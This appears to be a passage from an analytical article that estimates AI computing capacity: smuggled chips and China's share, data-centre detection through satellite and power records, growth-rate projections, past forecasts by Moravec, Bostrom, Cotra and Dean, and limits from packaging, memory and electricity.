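CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may advertise the same chips.

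Customs records depend less on press reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers with the same computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. Ordinary differences in how the two countries record trade could explain part of the gap. Some of these chips may already be counted in the allegations, so adding the 180,000 to that count could include them twice.

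Counting only transactions that appear in documents gives a far lower figure. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case alone. Such a count can confirm that restricted chips reach China but is of little use for estimating how many.

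### How far smuggling could raise China's total

If Chinese companies had 1 million H100e from legal and domestic sources at the end of 2025, smuggled chips would change the total as follows:

| Estimate of smuggled chips | Smuggled (million H100e) | China's total (million H100e) | Share of the 20 million sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Epoch AI, low | 0.29 | 1.3 | 6% |
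| Epoch AI, median | 0.66 | 1.7 | 8% |
| Epoch AI, high | 1.6 | 2.6 | 13% |
| Market method alone, high | 2.3 | 3.3 | 17% |

If Epoch AI's high estimate of smuggling is correct, China's total AI computing power was 2.6 times the count without smuggling, so more than 60% of it arrived illegally. That total would still be less than a fifth of the 14.2 million H100e that the five US hyperscalers owned.

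The world total also limits how much computing power could have been smuggled. If, as Epoch AI assumes, none of the smuggled chips came from the largest US owners, they must have come out of the 3.4 million H100e left for everyone else. The highest estimate of smuggling, 2.3 million, would take two-thirds of that and leave 1.1 million for all the smaller cloud companies, businesses and laboratories in the rest of the world, which is possible but hard to believe. The median estimate, 660,000, would leave them about 2.7 million.

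A newer count by Epoch AI, based on customs records and domestic production, puts China's share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at about 10%, slightly above the 8% in the median row. The two figures cover different periods, so they needn't match exactly, but the comparison supports the middle of the range over either end.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) and thinks much of this is in Southeast Asia. It calls this the most uncertain part of its estimate. Adding the rented chips to those in China gives a total of 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), which is more relevant than the figure for China alone when estimating what Chinese companies could use.

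In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked backwards from how much computing China's AI models and their users would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the result depends heavily on Corvino's assumption that about 20% of the Chinese fleet is operating at any moment. Changing that figure by one percentage point moves the result by about 186,000 H100e, so an error of five points could change it by almost a million.

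### What power and chip records can reveal

A large Chinese data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the Inner Mongolia site from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. By June 2025, coloured streaks in the images showed that fans on the first building's cooling towers were turning. Later, parked cars and water vapour over the towers helped show which buildings were in use. One part of the campus lacked the cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch AI left it out. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100e.

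An observer would have had about 20 months' warning before the first building opened. But Horinger is a favourable case, because construction began with an official ceremony and Epoch AI could also use company disclosures. Someone looking for an undeclared site would first have to find it among the other large buildings in China.

Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt with Huawei's chips. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia's GB200s, the site would have about 206,000 H100e, 2.5 times as many. A best estimate for a Chinese site can be based on Chinese chips unless there is evidence of others, but an upper bound has to allow for smuggled Blackwells.

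Power use makes one huge site much easier to find than many small ones. The 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate would need roughly 550 to 960 megawatts of IT power, depending on the mix of GB200s and H100s. In one place, they would form one of the largest data centres in the world. Divided equally among 100 sites, they would need only 5 to 10 megawatts at each, compared with 42 megawatts at Horinger's first building. Three thousand GB200s need only about 6 megawatts, so power records alone might miss even some of the large projects covered by Baker and colleagues' proposals.

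Records of the chips themselves would help with small sites. CNAS proposes that exporters notify the US government when restricted chips cross a border or change owners, and that chips include software that lets owners prove the chips are not in China. ChinaTalk places more emphasis on requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Each proposal would provide information the other lacks, since tracking a chip to a data centre in Malaysia doesn't show who rents it, and a list of cloud customers doesn't include anyone who uses smuggled chips privately.

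Neither proposal would reveal chips that Huawei made and didn't report. The best way to limit estimates of their number is to look at the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which Huawei has trouble obtaining. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Secret production could therefore add significantly to China's total, but it could not bring Huawei's output close to Nvidia's without much more memory than Epoch AI considers likely.

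## Estimating the ceiling at a later date

The estimates so far are for dates that have passed, but a cipher designer or a regulator often needs a figure for several years ahead. One way to get it is to extend a measured growth rate:

computing power later = computing power now × (growth per year)^years.

The other is to forecast spending and price-performance separately and multiply them:

computing power later = spending later × computing power per dollar later.

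With either method, a small difference in the yearly growth rate soon makes a large difference to the estimate. Growth of 2.5-fold a year gives about 16-fold growth in three years, while 3.3-fold a year gives about 36-fold.

### Which growth rate to use

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year at 16-bit precision. They fitted this rate to 57 machines that were among the world's ten most powerful when they started running, between 2019 and early 2025. The rate of 3.3 is Epoch AI's estimate for the world's whole stock of AI chips, which also grows when companies build more machines of the same size. The table adds three other rates from Pilz and colleagues.

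| Quantity | Growth per year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest TOP500 machine (64-bit, 1994–2023) | 1.45 | 3 | 6 |
| Leading AI machines of governments and universities | 1.9 | 7 | 25 |
| Leading AI machines, all owners | 2.5 | 16 | 98 |
| Leading AI machines of companies | 2.7 | 20 | 143 |
| World's stock of AI chips | 3.3 | 36 | 391 |

Applying the growth rate of the world's computing stock to the largest machine would overestimate the largest machine's computing power by a factor of 2.3 after three years and a factor of 4 after five.

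The estimated growth rate also depends on the numerical precision used to measure performance. When Pilz and colleagues used the fastest precision each machine supported, from 32 bits down to 8, their estimate of annual performance growth for companies' machines rose from 2.7-fold to 3.0-fold. Some of that extra growth came from the move to 8-bit chips, which can happen only once.

The total operations in the largest training runs grew faster still, by 4.2-fold a year (3.0 × 1.4), because the length of those runs also grew 1.4-fold a year. If run length kept growing at that pace, the largest run would last 16 months in 2030, so this part of the growth may not continue.

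A badly chosen starting point can cause as large an error as a wrong growth rate, because the size of the largest machine rises in jumps. The US machine Frontier was the leading AI supercomputer in both June 2022 and June 2023, with the 16-bit performance of about 14,600 H100s. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from June 2022 would give the equivalent of 181,000 H100s by March 2025, close to the 200,000 in xAI's Colossus. Starting from June 2023 would give only 72,000, and starting from Meta's leading machine of June 2024, with 24,576 H100s, would give 49,000. Starting from a line fitted through many machines is safer than starting from the leading machine on a single date.

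The growth rate of 2.5-fold a year has held up so far. Starting from Colossus's 200,000 H100e in March 2025, it gives about 920,000 by November 2026, when the larger of Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene had at least 1.06 million. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading machines' electricity needs doubled every year. At that rate, Colossus's 300 megawatts would grow to about 850 by September 2026, when Colossus 2 had about 946. These tests are easy to pass because they cover less than two years. Pilz and colleagues' table of rounded projections was too low. It gives a million H100e and 1 gigawatt for June 2027, but Colossus 2 had almost reached that power nine months earlier.

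### Multiplying spending by price-performance

The second method helps show what could slow growth. According to Pilz and colleagues, the hardware cost of the leading machines grew 1.9-fold a year. Since their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a dollar must have bought about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before (2.5 ÷ 1.9). Performance per chip improved faster, by 1.6-fold a year, but newer chips also cost more. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in performance per chip would therefore overstate the growth in computing power, giving 3.0-fold a year.

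Ajeya Cotra used this method in 2020 to model when someone could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that her model has a third factor, algorithmic progress, which is the reduction in operations needed for a given result as methods improve. Algorithmic progress changes what an actor can do with its hardware but not how much hardware it has, so an estimate of computing power should leave it out.

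Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so that a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much each year. She expected both the fall in prices and the growth in spending to level off eventually, and spending may soon reach her limit of 1% of GDP. On the trend that Pilz and colleagues found, the leading machine of 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware in a data centre costing another $90 billion. If one actor paid for it all in a single year, this would be close to 1% of a $30 trillion economy. Once spending reached the limit, it could grow only as fast as GDP, which Cotra expected to grow by about 3% a year, and most of the growth in computing power would have to come from cheaper hardware.

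Multiplying spending by price-performance ignores the added cost of expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI, includes this adjustment cost. A projection that leaves it out is probably too high if spending rises very fast.

### Brain-scale hardware: which machine, and whose?

In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to predict when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina at 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its processing power at 10^14 instructions per second.

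The best supercomputers of 1998 could perform a few trillion instructions per second, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed his estimate of the brain's computing power within ten years. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate a person when real people were cheaper. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when enough computing power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Basing the estimate on a $1,000 machine instead of a supercomputer therefore made the date more than a decade later.

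Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his own predictions had changed for the same reason:

| Date of prediction | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
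| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the computing power needed rose 100-fold, which adds about ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. Reducing the assumed budget from $3 billion to $1,000 adds about 32 years, so it accounts for most of the delay.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated when supercomputers would match the brain's computing power. He started from the best supercomputer in December 1997, which could perform 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. His low estimate for the brain was Moravec's 10^14, and his high estimate was 10^17, for a simulation of every neuron. If supercomputer speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, it would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines that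 fast.

Bostrom's predicted dates for supercomputer speeds were good. He noted in 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 FLOPS. China's TaihuLight came just short of 10^17 FLOPS in 2016, and Summit, which led the TOP500 in 2019, had a theoretical peak of 2 × 10^17 FLOPS.

Moravec's price trend also held up fairly well. Grace (2015) found that a billion operations per second cost about $3, compared with about $1 on an extrapolation of Moravec's 1997 graph. A $2,000 gaming card (0.33 H100e) can now perform about 6.5 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second. If each operation counts as one of Moravec's instructions, a generous assumption, $1,000 already buys more computing power than he thought the brain required.

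Both men were wrong about who would have the fastest machines. By March 2025, the largest known AI supercomputer belonged to an AI company, and its hardware cost about 350 times as much as the machine Moravec thought too valuable for AI. An estimator therefore has to project what the particular actor could afford. In 2000, Bostrom similarly suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy.

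### How later forecasts turned out

Cotra assumed in 2020 that by 2025 the most expensive training run would use $1 billion of computing, in 2020 dollars. This was the cost of a single run, whether public or secret, and not the price of the hardware or a company's annual spending.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate track records. It asked them how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median was $35 million. Cotra had forecast much higher spending, though the two forecasts were for dates a year apart. Hadshar suggests that some forecasters may also have overlooked secret runs, which Cotra thought might cost two to eight times as much as published ones. Even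 multiplying the median by eight gives only $280 million, so secret runs can't explain most of the disagreement.

The superforecasters' forecast was much too low. Romeo Dean, who wrote AI 2027's compute forecast, puts the cost of training GPT-4 in mid-2022 at around $100 million. If so, OpenAI had already spent almost three times the superforecasters' figure for 2024 by about the time they made it. Meta's published details also suggest the figure was too low. Meta used about 16,000 H100s for at least 54 days to train Llama 3 405B, which would cost $41 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

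It is harder to tell whether anyone spent $1 billion on a single run by 2025. Dean estimates that OpenAI did a run in 2024 equivalent to using 100,000 H100s for four months, which would cost about $580 million at $2 an hour. Colossus cost $7 billion, but its hardware can be used for many runs. If it lasts three years, four months of its use costs about $780 million. Cotra's figure was therefore probably too high, but by less than a factor of two, while the superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of about 17.

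Cotra's 2020 forecast looks even more accurate when measured in operations. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. Dean's estimate for the 2024 run is 3 × 10^26. The superforecasters' median forecasts for spending and price imply only about 2.5 × 10^25.

In 2022 Cotra raised her assumption to 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar. At that rate, $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10^27 operations. The largest models of early 2026 seem to have needed fewer, about 10^27 according to a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post. Hadshar nevertheless concluded in 2023 that the forecasts of price-performance were already out of date. This conflict may arise because people count operations differently. At $2 an hour, an H100 offers 3.6 × 10^18 operations per dollar at its 8-bit peak, but only 5.9 × 10^17 at 16 bits and one-third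 utilisation, the fraction Cotra assumed in 2020.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's yearly growth rates with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. It concludes that Cotra was "pretty close" on spending and operations per dollar and that her serious error was in algorithmic progress, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*.

Dean's April 2025 forecast covers both the world's stock of AI chips and the stocks of individual companies. He expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of that year, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The next table compares his forecasts for the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's later estimates. For Google and xAI, the forecasts add the chips he expected each company to buy in 2025 to those he estimated it already owned.

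| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's stock of AI chips | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Computing power of the leading AI company (OpenAI) | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million |
| Chips Google owned | 4.0 million H100e | 4.98 million |
| Chips xAI owned | 1.5 million H100e | 0.62 million |
| Power per H100e | 750 watts | About 1,120 watts at OpenAI |

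Dean did well on the world total and on OpenAI, but his figure for xAI was more than twice Epoch AI's. He had relied on an announcement that xAI would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, and a company can easily miss a target like that. His estimate of electricity use was too low, since even the GB200, one of the most efficient chips available in 2025, needs about 826 watts per H100e before cooling.

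Dean's figure for the end of 2026 also looks reasonable. The data centres on Epoch AI's list had 15.8 million H100e in November, about 46% of the world's running capacity, which implies a total of about 34 million. If chips not yet installed are included, 40 million is plausible, although the uncertainty in the coverage allows anything from 20 to 53 million. His estimate for training runs was probably too high. He expected a run of 4 × 10^27 operations to finish by February 2026, about four times the LessWrong commenter's estimate.

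### What limits the supply

An estimator should compare any projection with the capacity to manufacture, power and house the hardware. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculations, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A process called advanced packaging joins them together. The scarcest of these sets the limit:

chips per year ≤ smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip, packaging capacity, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

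Dean expected packaging and memory to be the scarcest inputs. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the output of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so TSMC could make many more dies. Packaging and memory production each grew about 2.5-fold in 2024. He expected both to double each year after that, but reduced this to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to make. He also expected performance per area of silicon to improve 1.35-fold a year, so the computing power produced would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

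The evidence from 2026 supports him. In a March analysis listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the supply of logic dies, had limited AI chip production in 2025. Memory was still scarce late in 2026.

Dean thought a shortage of factory capacity for logic dies would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If performance gains stayed the same, the computing power produced each year would then grow about fivefold in three years instead of elevenfold. Warnings about technical limits deserve some scepticism. Moravec recounts that experienced engineers in the mid-1970s thought chips were close to their limits, and that similar warnings appeared in 1996. Manufacturers overcame the earlier problems, often with methods that laboratories had already developed. A shortage of production lines over the next year or two is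 easier to predict, because new ones take time to build.

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main constraint on the largest machines. If their power needs kept doubling each year, the leading machine would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Its owner would need permits, grid connections and scarce electrical equipment, and might face local opposition. Epoch AI forecast 1 to 5 gigawatts for a single campus in 2030, and the trend would pass 5 gigawatts in 2029. Pilz and colleagues project 20 million H100e for the 9-gigawatt machine. At the same efficiency, 5 gigawatts would support about 11 million.

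There is little sign yet that electricity supply has slowed the leading machines, since Colossus 2 was slightly ahead of the trend in September 2026. It could limit the world's total computing power sooner. Dean expected manufacturers to produce 60 million H100e in 2027 and data centres to add 33 gigawatts. At the GB200's 826 watts per H100e, 33 gigawatts would run only 40 million. Running all 60 million would require much more efficient chips, which Dean expected that year.

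Construction time is most useful for estimates one or two years ahead. Huawei's first building at Horinger took about 20 months. A builder no faster than that could not have a new site running within a year unless work had already begun. An estimator could therefore count sites under construction instead of extending a trend. Some builders may be faster, and a strict upper bound has to allow for them.

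### Why an actor's share can change faster than the total

An actor's computing power grows faster than the world's when its share of the total rises. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading AI company's share to grow 1.5-fold, so the company's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold. Its share would rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later. An actor with 20% can increase its share at most fivefold, so growth from a rising share must eventually stop.

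Shares can change overnight because existing chips can move between companies. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, for example, required no new chips. A merger could have a larger effect. If Anthropic and xAI had combined their fleets at the end of 2025, they would have had about 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI. A company can also reassign its own machines. Dean assumed that by the end of 2027 Google would devote 90% of its AI computing to developing advanced AI. DeepMind had about 46% of Google's running chips at the end of 2025, so raising its share to 90% would almost double DeepMind's computing power.

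Export rules can shift the balance between countries almost as quickly. If the United States allowed Nvidia to sell China a million B300s, the sale would add about 2.5 million H100e to the roughly 1.7 million that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If packaging and memory already limited production, other customers would get fewer chips, and the world total would hardly change. Tighter rules work more slowly, because they stop new purchases but leave China with the chips it already has.

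When projecting a single actor's computing power, it therefore helps to try several growth rates and check what each would require. The table shows the results for OpenAI, starting from 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and assuming that all the chips are as efficient as a GB200.

| Growth from the end of 2025 | H100e at the end of 2027 | IT power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year, like the leading machines | 11 million | 9 gigawatts |
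| 3.4-fold a year, as in Dean's forecast | 20 million | 17 gigawatts |
| 17-fold in two years, as from 2023 to 2025 | 29 million | 24 gigawatts |

Dean expected the leading company to use around 10 gigawatts by then, which at this efficiency would run about 12 million H100e. A best estimate of 10 to 20 million seems reasonable, but the upper half would require more efficient chips or an unusually fast expansion of OpenAI's power supply. The 29 million in the last row would be surprising, but it is not an upper bound, because OpenAI could also take over capacity another company built.
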